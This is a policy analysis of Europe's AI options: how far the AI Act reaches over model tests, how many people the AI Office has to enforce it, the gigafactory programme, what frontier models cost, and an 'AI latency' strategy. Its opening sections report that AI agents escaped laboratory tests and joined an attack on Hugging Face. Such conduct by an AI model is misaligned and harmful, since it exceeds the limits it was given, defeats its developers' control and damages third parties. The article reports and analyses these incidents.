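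Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation. Its duties depend on events such as "placing on the market", and he sees no consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. Four MEPs, including Benifei, accept the narrow reading, that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", but object that this leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. There is also a policy argument for the narrow reading. The Act requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, and a company that risked a fine whenever a test went wrong might test less.

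The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. Regnier said that the law can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase", if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Act's wording gives this reading some support. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and a developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. Neither rule would achieve much if the Act applied only after release. The companies can reply that these rules concern models intended for the market, and that OpenAI's research model was not.

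The result may therefore differ between models, even within one incident. The US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release a few days before agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI was already selling the model in the EU, Article 2(8) should not exempt that test, because it covers only activity before a model goes on the market. The same would apply to any Anthropic test run on a model already on sale in the EU. Mythos 5 is a harder case, because Anthropic had given it only to selected partners.

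The Commission would need a less direct argument for the two research models. The EU guidelines on internal use strengthened the case that the Act covered Mythos, but they help less here because a test is hardly essential to a service sold in the Union. A better argument would be that the developer, by missing what its agents were doing in tests, failed to assess the risks of developing its commercial models. Bloomberg's sources described a similar failure of risk assessment during internal research.

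Article 2(8) also has its own exception, for "testing in real-world conditions". In the Act, this phrase means a planned trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory. An accidental break-in at a real company during a test does not fit that definition well.

The Commission seems to have a good case over the commercial models but a weak one over the research models. That weakness matters because an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Regnier's condition that an incident must affect the EU's internal market is another difficulty. The German wiki has the clearest link to an EU country, but it suffered the least harm. Hugging Face was seriously harmed, but it is an American company. The Commission was probably trying to establish an effect on the internal market when it asked which incidents had affected European companies.

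If the companies win the argument, European victims would have to rely on other laws. The EU has shelved its plan for AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm. The general law on defective products remains, but Gori pointed out that it lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. A developer could easily raise that defence if its AI agent escaped from a test. A court would then have to decide whether the developer must also show what it did to prevent the escape.

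### How many people enforce the rules

Reports of the AI Office's size range from 35 to 145 people, mostly because they count different things. Virkkunen told a Polish MEP that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

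The smaller figures mostly describe one of those two teams. The Next Web's figure of 36 people for the unit that evaluates advanced models almost certainly refers to the safety team. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the French non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that about 35 people worked on enforcement, which matches the compliance team. The New Indian Express gave a total of around 125 in October, which may reflect departures or a narrower definition of staff, but no public source explains it.

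McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, described an office that was already expanding by 38 people. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed those posts, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. They are separate from the 38 people already in the safety team.

The two relevant teams therefore have about 70 people to supervise every developer that sells general-purpose models to Europeans. UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more technical staff than both teams together. Five MEPs warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Touzet advised concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models, which is roughly what the Commission has done since October. Even so, a case against OpenAI or Anthropic needs people who can read a technical incident report and judge what the company left out. The extra 38 would help, but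 if the Commission opens proceedings this winter, they will probably arrive after the work has begun.

### What enforcement could cost Europe

The obvious political risk is retaliation from Washington. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and, according to The Next Web, threatened "substantial" tariffs. An EU official admitted to AFP in October that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology.

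The Google fine shows that the Commission is sometimes willing to take this risk. A case about escaped agents would also be easier to defend in Washington than one about competition or copyright, because at least one of the victims was American. Two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, responded to the Hugging Face incident with a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most expensive models. But Trump opposes regulating the sector, so this sympathy in Congress may not protect Europe from tariffs. Doing nothing would also harm the EU. Researchers and civil-society groups told the Commission in July that the credibility of the whole regime depended on using penalties where appropriate, and Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

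If the Commission ordered OpenAI to take GPT-5.6 off the EU market, European companies would lose access to it, as they did to Fable 5 in June when Washington cut them off. A withdrawal would also do little to prevent further escapes, because the agents escaped from American laboratories, where OpenAI could go on testing the same model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made the related point to Soares that a developer can tell the regulator it has shut one model down and is using another.

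Withdrawal makes more sense when the product itself is dangerous, for example if a model on sale were helping customers attack European networks. Even then, it would work only for closed models.

Pandit suggested that regulators could instead require developers to limit their models' internet access until they had fixed the safety problems. This would barely affect European users. If the companies are right about the exemption, the Commission may be unable to order this for a research model, but the companies could still agree to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have already announced tighter controls on their tests. If they offered these as formal commitments, the Commission could make them binding without fining the companies, taking a product away from Europeans, or waiting for a court to settle what the exemption means. The threat of proceedings gives both companies a reason to offer commitments,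 but the EU would have to check whether they kept them, which again requires skilled staff and access to the laboratories.

### What von der Leyen pledged

Von der Leyen addressed the wider issues raised by the incidents in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September. She said she would bring together the leading AI laboratories to discuss how to "pace" the technology, according to Soares. She also argued that the AI Act put Europe "in the position to shape global efforts" at regulation and promised closer work with middle powers such as Canada, The New Indian Express reported in October. She did not promise a pause, a legal limit on capabilities or a new law. In the week of the speech, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

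The word "pace" came from the industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that safety research needed time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Von der Leyen was inviting companies to discuss an idea their leaders had already endorsed, so they should be more willing to attend. Getting them to commit would be much harder, because each company would fall behind if it slowed down and its rivals did not.

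Members of the European Parliament gave the pledge a mixed reception. Sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). This objection is weaker for safety rules than for pace. The EU can make a foreign company meet conditions before it sells a model in Europe, but it has no similar power over how quickly the company trains the next one in America. Chinese developers would also have to slow down, or the American ones would have an excuse not to. An agreement on pace would therefore need the support of the American government and probably the Chinese one. Von der Leyen can offer to host the talks but cannot commit either government.

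## Building frontier models in Europe

Rules and negotiations can change how American companies test and sell their models, but Europe still has to get the models from them. The industrial response is meant to reduce that dependence by paying for European data centres, chips and models. The table lists the largest parts of this response as of early December 2026.

| Programme | Who is behind it | Money | Date and status |
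|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body | €2.6 billion | Under way, with 19 sites in 16 countries |
| AI gigafactories | EuroHPC, 18 member states and private consortia | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Call opened 30 July 2026; no site chosen |
| Tech Sovereignty Package | European Commission | €200 billion of private investment hoped for | Proposed 3 June 2026; its two laws need the approval of Parliament and Council |
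| European Frontier AI Initiative | France, Germany and the Commission | Public and private | Planned for early 2026; still taking expert advice in July |
| Stake in Mistral | ASML | 11%, worth about €1.3 billion in September 2025 | Complete |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | European Commission | Investment in company shares | Proposed late November 2026 |
| Industrial AI blueprint | Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy | None of its own | Published 30 November 2026; advisory |
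| Paris pledges | More than 80 companies | Over €3 billion | Announced 3 December 2026 |

### Factories and gigafactories

EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, pools EU and national money to buy supercomputers. It has organised its AI factories around these machines, and the factories give start-ups and smaller firms free technical help. The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be much bigger. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the call seeks four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000.

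Private consortia would build and run the sites. Public money would pay for computing time, giving each site a large, reliable customer from the start, as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains. A medium site can receive up to €100 million from the EU in its first phase and €400 million in its second, and a large site twice as much, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. EU funding for seven sites comes to €5 billion, which national governments are to match.

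Only the first phase, about €1 billion, is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have not agreed. In January, EU law had set aside up to €4.12 billion for the gigafactories. *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*, an article in the Czech business newspaper e15, reports that the Commission also halved its planned support from €20 billion to €10 billion. The two figures may not be comparable, because the €20 billion announced in 2025 included some private investment.

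The call opened seven months later than the Commission had promised, with bids due on 12 November. EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline means little, because consortia tend to bid late, but EuroHPC then postponed twice more. On 5 November it extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). On 25 November it extended the deadline for large sites to 30 December, as reported in ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

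Far more places want to host a gigafactory than have found the money for one. Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and said member states had asked for it to arrange financing and contracts. She had expected four or five projects when the Commission first asked for expressions of interest, but it received 77 for 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

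Some bidders doubt that the sites would be profitable. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that three participants told the news site Reporter that the industry's early interest was giving way to scepticism about the business model. Industry experts told Reporter that the main problem was that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They estimated that about 30% of demand is for training and 70% for running finished models, whereas the call requires an equal split.

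Bidders negotiating for better terms have a reason to complain, but others had said the same months earlier. European cloud companies told reporters in May that customers rarely made binding bookings, according to cash.ch's *Europas KI-Gigafactories*. The Dutch government had already dropped the idea in March in favour of computing capacity that grows with demand. The German government instead offered to guarantee a minimum level of use, which would protect investors but leave taxpayers paying for idle chips if demand fell short.

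The gigafactories will also come late. EuroHPC plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants each site running within 18 months of signing its contract. Virkkunen hopes that projects can start by late 2027, in which case the last site could open as late as spring 2029. The sites will probably run on American hardware, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. A gigafactory would therefore protect Europeans from an order like the one that shut down Fable 5, but not from an American order that stopped chip deliveries.

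### Chips, electricity and private capital

The Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June contains two proposed laws. The Cloud and AI Development Act would speed up permits for data centres that meet certain criteria. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these include supporting essential public services, helping to stabilise the electricity grid and using chips designed or made in the EU. The Chips Act 2.0 would expand chip manufacturing and encourage buyers to commit to future production, according to Industrial News' *EU advances chips and AI sovereignty plan*. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping tech sovereignty plan amid fears of foreign dependence* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council must negotiate both laws before they take effect. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

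The Chips Act of 2023 is a discouraging precedent. It aimed to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, a target that cash.ch says is widely considered unreachable. Intel dropped its plan for a large factory in Magdeburg, and another American company, Wolfspeed, also failed to go ahead with a planned plant in the Saarland. Demand agreements address one cause of such failures, a manufacturer's fear of having no customers, but they cannot make a foreign company build in Europe.

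A senior EU official said the package also aims to raise the power demand of European data centres from 12 to 60 gigawatts by 2035, according to the German digital-rights site Netzpolitik in *Stromfresser sollen uns souverän machen*. Data centres already use 22% of Ireland's electricity, but only 4% of Germany's. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory expected the plan to weaken environmental rules and raise electricity bills. Marielle-Sophie Düh, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, complained that the Commission never defined sovereignty and had reduced it largely to industrial policy.

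Most of the money would have to be private. The package includes an expected €200 billion from companies (The National, 2026), and Virkkunen said at its launch that "taxpayers cannot foot this bill alone" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*). The Commission then began consulting governments and the European Investment Bank about a way to buy shares in strategic technology companies. In late November it proposed the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund as part of its draft law on quantum technology, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are un nou plan de acțiune pentru a alimenta economia europeană*. The fund could invest in companies and projects in AI, chips and space.

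The largest private commitment to a European model developer so far involves ASML. Kaufmann (2026), in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, reported for DW that ASML took an 11% stake in Mistral as part of a funding round announced in September 2025, which raised about €1.7 billion at a valuation of nearly €12 billion. Bernhard Rohleder, the head of the German digital industry association Bitkom, told Kaufmann that "a great deal can be achieved with €12 billion", but that figure was Mistral's valuation, and the company could spend only the money it had raised.

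At a conference in Paris on 3 December, President Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens would work together on AI. Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity for advanced models, while BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will set up chip design centres, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total. The French presidency, which hosted the conference, estimated that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035, but these projects are still pledges.

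The plan by Mistral and ASML matters more for frontier AI than its place in a long list suggests. A model developer needs chips that are reliably available for months at a time, and the plan would give Mistral a direct claim on such chips.

### Advice from the Expert Forum and Jim Snabe

Two groups have advised the European Commission on what to do next, and they disagree about how much the frontier matters. One is the AI Office's Expert Forum, which brought together European AI developers, investors, researchers and officials. In findings the Commission published on 15 July, its members warned that the next one to two years could be decisive. They said private investment drives frontier AI everywhere, so Europe must first become an attractive place to invest. Their most urgent priorities for those two years were computing infrastructure and the energy to run it. They also wanted more capital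 for growing companies, clearer rules on using copyrighted and personal data for training, and better ways to attract and keep talent.

Some of the experts also recommended that governments back a few high-risk projects in which Europe could lead, including alternatives to today's methods of building AI. Others stressed access to foreign models and cooperation with partners that face similar constraints. The forum wanted ambitious targets for 2030 and institutions able to meet them. Some of its members would benefit from the public support they recommended. The AI Office promised to rank the recommendations and work with others to implement them.

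Snabe's blueprint gives less weight to frontier models. He warned that Europe has 12 to 18 months to get into the race for industrial AI, meaning AI for factories, vehicles, farms and hospitals (The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe’s AI lag*). He argued that Europe has the engineering knowledge and industrial data needed to succeed there. He told the Financial Times that the EU should invest in specialised industrial models instead of competing at any price with the most advanced American and Chinese ones (Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*).

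Snabe's argument about industrial data may be right, but he chairs Siemens, which would gain from a policy centred on industrial AI. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into his appointment after campaign groups complained about possible conflicts of interest. He has suspended several outside roles, including a seat on a Google Cloud advisory council.

The blueprint has ten initiatives, six for industries and four for the technology they rely on. For chips, Snabe proposes a European design house and advanced factories, which the EU could get by attracting a foreign manufacturer or by founding its own company and licensing leading chipmakers' methods, according to HeadTopics' *EU-Blaupause*. Snabe published his initial recommendations in November instead of waiting until March 2027 because AI was moving so fast, IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) reported. The recommendations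 are open for public consultation until 22 January, according to Fakti.bg, and the Commission will report on progress in March, Key4biz reports.

His window of 12 to 18 months ends between November 2027 and May 2028, and on the current timetable, few if any gigafactories will be running by then.

### Tripling a share of a growing total

The blueprint's most concrete target is Snabe's goal of raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030. Because the world total is also growing, Europe's own capacity would have to far more than triple.

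Suppose that Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2026 and aims to reach 15% in four years. If the world's capacity grows by a factor g each year, Europe's must grow by a factor of 3 × g⁴ over the four years. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's capacity grew at that rate, it would increase about 39-fold in four years (2.5⁴ ≈ 39). Europe would need the same growth to keep its 5% share and about 117-fold growth to reach 15%, which means multiplying its capacity by about 3.3 every year.

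| World growth per year | World total after four years | Growth Europe needs to reach 15% | Europe's share of all new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 39-fold | 117-fold | 15% |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 48-fold | 16% |
| 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 15-fold | 17% |

Slower growth makes the task much smaller in absolute terms but barely changes the share of new chips Europe must buy. At 2.5-fold growth, almost all the chips in use in 2030 will be ones that have not been sold yet, so Europe needs about 15% of all sales from now on. If growth slows, today's chips make up more of the total, and Europe needs a slightly larger share of new ones to offset its low starting share. In every case, it must immediately triple its share of purchases and keep it at that level. Epoch AI estimates that all countries other than the United States and China have together received 18% of new AI compute since 2022,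 and Europe alone would need almost as much.

The calculation assumes that the total number of chips in use grows at the rate Epoch AI gives for new chips, which is true only if sales have grown steadily for some time. It also ignores chips that owners retire. If Europe's share is 7%, as Atomico estimates, the required growth falls from 117-fold to about 84-fold. The target would be easier still to meet if it counted American companies' data centres in Europe.

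According to HeadTopics, the blueprint calls for 36 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030. If that is the 15% share, world capacity would be 240 gigawatts, eight times the 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Europe's capacity, which the *Europe 2031* group lists as about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, would have to grow 18-fold. This multiple is much lower than 117 because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

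Even 18-fold growth would exceed what forecasters expect. According to ADZ's *Der Hunger der Maschinen*, a study for the Commission put the EU's total data centre capacity at 12.4 gigawatts in 2025. It projected 28 gigawatts for 2030, or 33 in its fastest scenario. The Commission's aim of 60 gigawatts by 2035 implies about 27 in 2030 if capacity grows by the same percentage each year. The comparison is rough because Europe as a whole has more capacity than the EU, but websites, banks and offices also need much of that capacity.

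The seven gigafactories would contribute little to the 36-gigawatt target. The Portuguese government has guaranteed its candidate for a large site a grid connection of 260 megavolt-amperes, which is at most 260 megawatts. Seven sites of that size would use about 1.8 gigawatts, or 5% of the target. The gigafactories would cost about €30 billion, so at the same price per gigawatt, the 34 gigawatts that Europe lacks would cost about €560 billion. This is probably an underestimate, because four of the seven sites are smaller than Portugal's, so the €30 billion would buy less than 1.8 gigawatts.

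### The cost of a frontier model

Estimates of what it would cost Europe to join the leaders differ mainly in what they include. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, the economics columnist Keynes mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years to build a frontier model. She attributes it to what "some imagine" and compares the idea to dreaming of becoming an Olympic sprinter, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. It is 80 times the public money planned for the gigafactories, and 400 times the roughly €2 billion that would be firm if member states match the EU's first €1 billion.

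Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, estimated in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (October 2024) that training one model would cost about $60 billion in 2030 if past cost growth continued. He relied on research that found the cost of training the largest models rising about 2.4- to 2.6-fold a year. The same research put the cost of data centres and chips at about ten times the training cost, so Martens estimated up to $500 billion for infrastructure. A developer can use the same chips for several models, but he calculated that they lose all their value in eight and a half months as better ones appear.

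More recently, the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that proposed a "CERN for AI", projected in its *Frontier AI initiative* that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. It also says that development costs rise 3.5-fold a year. If a frontier model costs $1 billion in 2027, one in 2030 would cost about $43 billion at that rate, but only $14 billion at the lower rate Martens used. The 2030 estimates are therefore very sensitive to the growth rate, and none of them accounts for a new method that makes training much cheaper.

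DeepSeek had spent perhaps $500 million on chips when it matched a model that OpenAI had released in full the month before. Europe can afford to follow the leaders at that distance, since Mistral raised more than three times as much in 2025 alone. But the cost of following rises as the frontier advances, and Mistral is now eight to ten months behind the Americans. The sums the EU has already discussed are enough to fund a laboratory that follows the leaders, but matching them would take hundreds of billions of euros in private money that nobody has promised.

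### The researchers' disagreement in June

Days after the June export order, the Science Media Center, which collects experts' comments for journalists, asked European AI researchers how Europe should respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that the researchers agreed the order was a warning but disagreed on the remedy.

Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said Europe had to develop and run capable models of its own, because American ones can be "shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons". Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint effort in foundation models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought one European provider would not be enough. Many plans for a substitute rely on open-weight models, and he warned against counting on companies to keep publishing them.

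Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not believe that Europe could compete with American companies in building models as good as Mythos, and he advised it to secure access through contracts and trade policy instead. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen thought Mistral had "fallen far behind" in two years. He thought new companies would not solve the problem because Europe lacks large data centres and does not generate enough power. Germany's electricity output has dropped back to its 1985 level.

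Geiping's point about power is strongest for Germany. Total generation is only part of the problem, because a large data centre needs a great deal of power in one place. ADZ reports that a project can wait years for a connection where the grid is full, and that developers are moving away from the big cities and looking more to Scandinavia. A European programme could build in whichever countries have power available. This would be harder for a German programme, or for one that gave every participating country its own site. EuroHPC expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven countries.

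The Airbus comparison is more useful for the politics than for the economics. France and Germany founded Airbus in 1970 with public support, and it took more than thirty years to deliver as many aircraft as Boeing. This slow pace was viable because an airliner sells for decades. An AI model is out of date within a year, so a European programme that took ten years to reach today's frontier would have no competitive product.

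Rieck and Röttger disagree less than their tone suggests. Rieck asked for capable models that Europe controls, and Röttger denied that Europe could match the best American ones. Both can be right if a weaker European model is good enough to keep a company running when it loses its American supplier. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy took a similar middle position. He said that digital sovereignty means being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, not being self-sufficient.

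Kutyniok's proposal for an Airbus for AI is a point of real disagreement because the money would go toward catching up. That could work only if Röttger is wrong about European competitiveness and Geiping is wrong about power.

### A joint European laboratory

The official proposal for a joint laboratory is the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission planned as the best-funded non-profit AI programme in the world. CFG supports it, arguing that a non-profit with public and private backing could concentrate on risky research that companies neglect because they have to release products quickly. The initiative would aim for models that are more reliable as well as more capable, which would suit Europe's industries and public services. Private investors would take over projects that were ready for the market. Canada, Switzerland and the UK could join and contribute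 talent, money and computing capacity.

The initiative was due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The Expert Forum that was to inform it first met in April, and in July the AI Office was still promising updates on it. The research institutes DFKI in Germany and Inria in France planned a smaller joint AI centre, with offices from July and research under way by the end of the year, according to Kaufmann.

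CFG compares the initiative to CERN, the physics laboratory that its member countries run jointly. Physicists there share a machine that no single member would pay for, and no single member would pay for frontier compute either. A joint laboratory could also avoid some of the gigafactories' delays by putting most of its chips in one place. But CERN publishes its results, whereas CFG wants the AI laboratory to do security-sensitive research and protect it from spies, so the members would have to agree on who may see the work and who owns it. CFG also advises against deciding by consensus, citing the experience of earlier European ventures. That may be hard to achieve, because the governments that would have to give up their vetoes needed extra months to settle their gigafactory budgets.

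Martens also objected that public programmes of this kind have no customers. Microsoft and Google can put a new model into software that hundreds of millions of people already use, and the revenue pays for the next one. A European laboratory would have to build that business from nothing or sell through an American company. Martens therefore thought that public money could replace missing private investment but not missing markets. Two years later, industry experts named weak demand as the main problem with the gigafactories, which supports his view. His criticism would also apply to the €100 billion for AI infrastructure that the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi proposed in 2024, ten times the public money in the current gigafactory plan.

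Governments could provide some of the missing demand themselves. Rohleder wants them to be anchor customers for European AI companies, and the gigafactory call applies the same idea to computing time. If ministries and hospitals bought European models, developers would have revenue to pay for the next ones, but these public bodies would often be using weaker models than private firms use.

### Useful models below the frontier

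Martens concluded that Europe should aim to "prosper below the tech frontier". A company can adapt an existing model to its own data, for example to run a production line or check insurance claims, at a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. He argued that most of the economic gain comes from such uses, so the EU should make it easier for businesses to adopt them. Snabe's blueprint has a similar emphasis, and Keynes finds that the AI boom is already visible in European economic data even though only one of the 64 top language models is European.

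This is a more convincing growth strategy than trying to overtake the Americans. Lennart Kuhn of DFKI also told Kaufmann that overtaking the United States in the short term was not the key question for Mistral, and that a European provider could compete on control over data and infrastructure. A hospital may reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that lets it keep patient records on its own machines.

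Whether building applications on existing models is a good strategy for shocks depends on the underlying model. In 2024, Martens welcomed closer collaboration between European start-ups and American technology companies. But an application that a European firm builds on Claude or GPT stops working if Washington cuts off the model, however specialised the firm's own data. The same application keeps working if it runs on a European or open model. Snabe's call for European industrial models is better suited to such a shock, provided their developers do not start from an American model that they can reach only over the internet.

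Cybersecurity is the clearest exception to the argument for staying below the frontier. A model that is good enough for a production line remains so when OpenAI releases a better one, but a bank's security team has to find the flaws in its systems before an attacker does, and the attacker may be using a newer model.

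## AI latency: being able to build a substitute in a crisis

Europe can prosper below the frontier only while someone keeps supplying it with models. In case that supply stops, Guy Ward-Jackson of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, and Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute propose "AI latency", the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis without building a frontier model now. Their paper, *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, appeared on 11 May 2026, a month before the American export order.

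### What Europe would keep ready

The term "latency" comes from nuclear strategy. A country has nuclear latency if it has no nuclear weapon but has the industry, material and experts to make one fairly quickly. Japan is the clearest example, because it has a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium that it could use to make bombs.

Ward-Jackson and McBride reject two alternatives. By an estimate they cite, building all of Europe's digital technology at home would cost $300 billion and take a decade. Adopting foreign AI as fast as possible makes economic sense, but leaves Europe with no fallback. Latency lies between the two and has five components:

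- A permanent laboratory or programme that repeatedly adapts the best open-weight models, partly through distillation, which means training one model on the output of a more capable one. Singapore does something similar with its state-backed SEA-LION models, which it builds on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.
- Shared computing capacity and good datasets on European soil.
- Experts in every stage of making a model, from preparing the data to testing and deployment.
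- Governments that regularly buy open-source systems and practise switching between suppliers.
- An agreement on what counts as a crisis.

A coalition of willing countries would start without waiting for the rest of Europe, and each member would contribute a national organisation. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest Mistral for France, the Sovereign Tech Agency for Germany, and UK AISI or the government's Incubator for AI for Britain. Of these, only Mistral has shown that it can train a large model. The German agency's strength is software maintenance, and UK AISI tests models that others have trained.

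They want a counterpart to Article 5, the NATO clause that treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. Their examples of a trigger are sudden export restrictions, regulatory divergence and a loss of access that affects critical sectors, but they do not say how many users must lose access, or for how long. The June order would have counted as a sudden export restriction the evening it arrived, but hardly as a loss that affects critical sectors, because Europeans had come to depend so little on Fable 5. Regulatory divergence is vaguer still, since European and American rules already differ. Article 5 would not settle the matter either, because it leaves each ally to decide what help to give.

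### The smart second mover

A more careful version of the adoption strategy includes a safeguard against dependence on one supplier. *The smart second mover*, a post co-written by Saa-Requejo on the economist Luis Garicano's blog Silicon Continent, compares Europe with Germany and the United States in the 19th century, which did well out of technologies that Britain had developed first. It argues that if several companies sell similar models, the profits may go to the businesses that use AI best. Europe should therefore deliberately stay behind the frontier, adopt AI quickly and use its large market to keep suppliers competing.

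The post proposes that every foundation model sold in Europe should have a standard interface for requests from other software. Companies that switch suppliers could take with them the data they used to adapt a model, and exclusive contracts would be illegal. The precedent is PSD2, the EU law that made banks open their systems to new financial firms. Calcara (2026) recommended similar standards in a policy brief for a Brussels research centre.

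In June, such an interface would have made it easier to move from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5, but both models were under Washington's control. The right to switch protects a company from one supplier's failure, but it protects against a government only if at least one alternative is beyond that government's reach. Open-weight models, which the post does not discuss, are the obvious alternative. Moving to one takes preparation even with a standard interface, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. The switching exercises in Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan would reveal such problems before a crisis.

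### Where a smaller model is enough

Many tasks do not need a frontier model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe transcribes recorded calls in 40 languages on a single chip, so a bank can keep the recordings in-house (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). Mistral published Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images for unsafe content, and says it outperforms models up to seven times its size. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier (*Open-weight models*).

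*EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, an essay from the weeks of the June cut-off, describes a legal research system that runs on Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Frontier models still write the system's code and check the smaller models' work. According to the essay, adapting a small model also takes time and costly expertise, which can cancel out the savings.

A government could move such tasks to smaller models before any crisis. A foreign government could not switch those models off, and fewer services would need a substitute when access to a better model ended.

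### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Between January and May, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months.

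These figures may understate how far open models lag, because developers can prepare a model for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on the private ones. Artificial Analysis recently rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train on most of the test. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 65 on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. For work that resembles no public test, a European government should plan for a lag closer to eight months than three.

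Mistral's Large 4, Europe's candidate for a substitute, placed behind several Chinese models in October's tests. Mistral then trained it for three more weeks before publishing its weights. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well agents work through a command line, rose from 28% to 41%, a point ahead of GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Nolan reported. Large 4 is still only fifth among open models on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*.

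### If developers stop publishing

Weights that Europeans had already downloaded would keep working, but they would fall further behind the frontier each month. If the best open model were six months behind when publication stopped, a year later it would be 18 months behind.

Some developers have already become less open. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through its own service, and as of late November Google had not released a new series of its open Gemma models since April, Tom's Hardware reported. Chinese developers that still publish their models may also slow down, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting data-centre chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made their models harder to distil. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to nine months.

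European laboratories would face the same defences if they tried to distil Claude or GPT. They could distil Chinese open models, but their progress would then depend on how fast those models improved.

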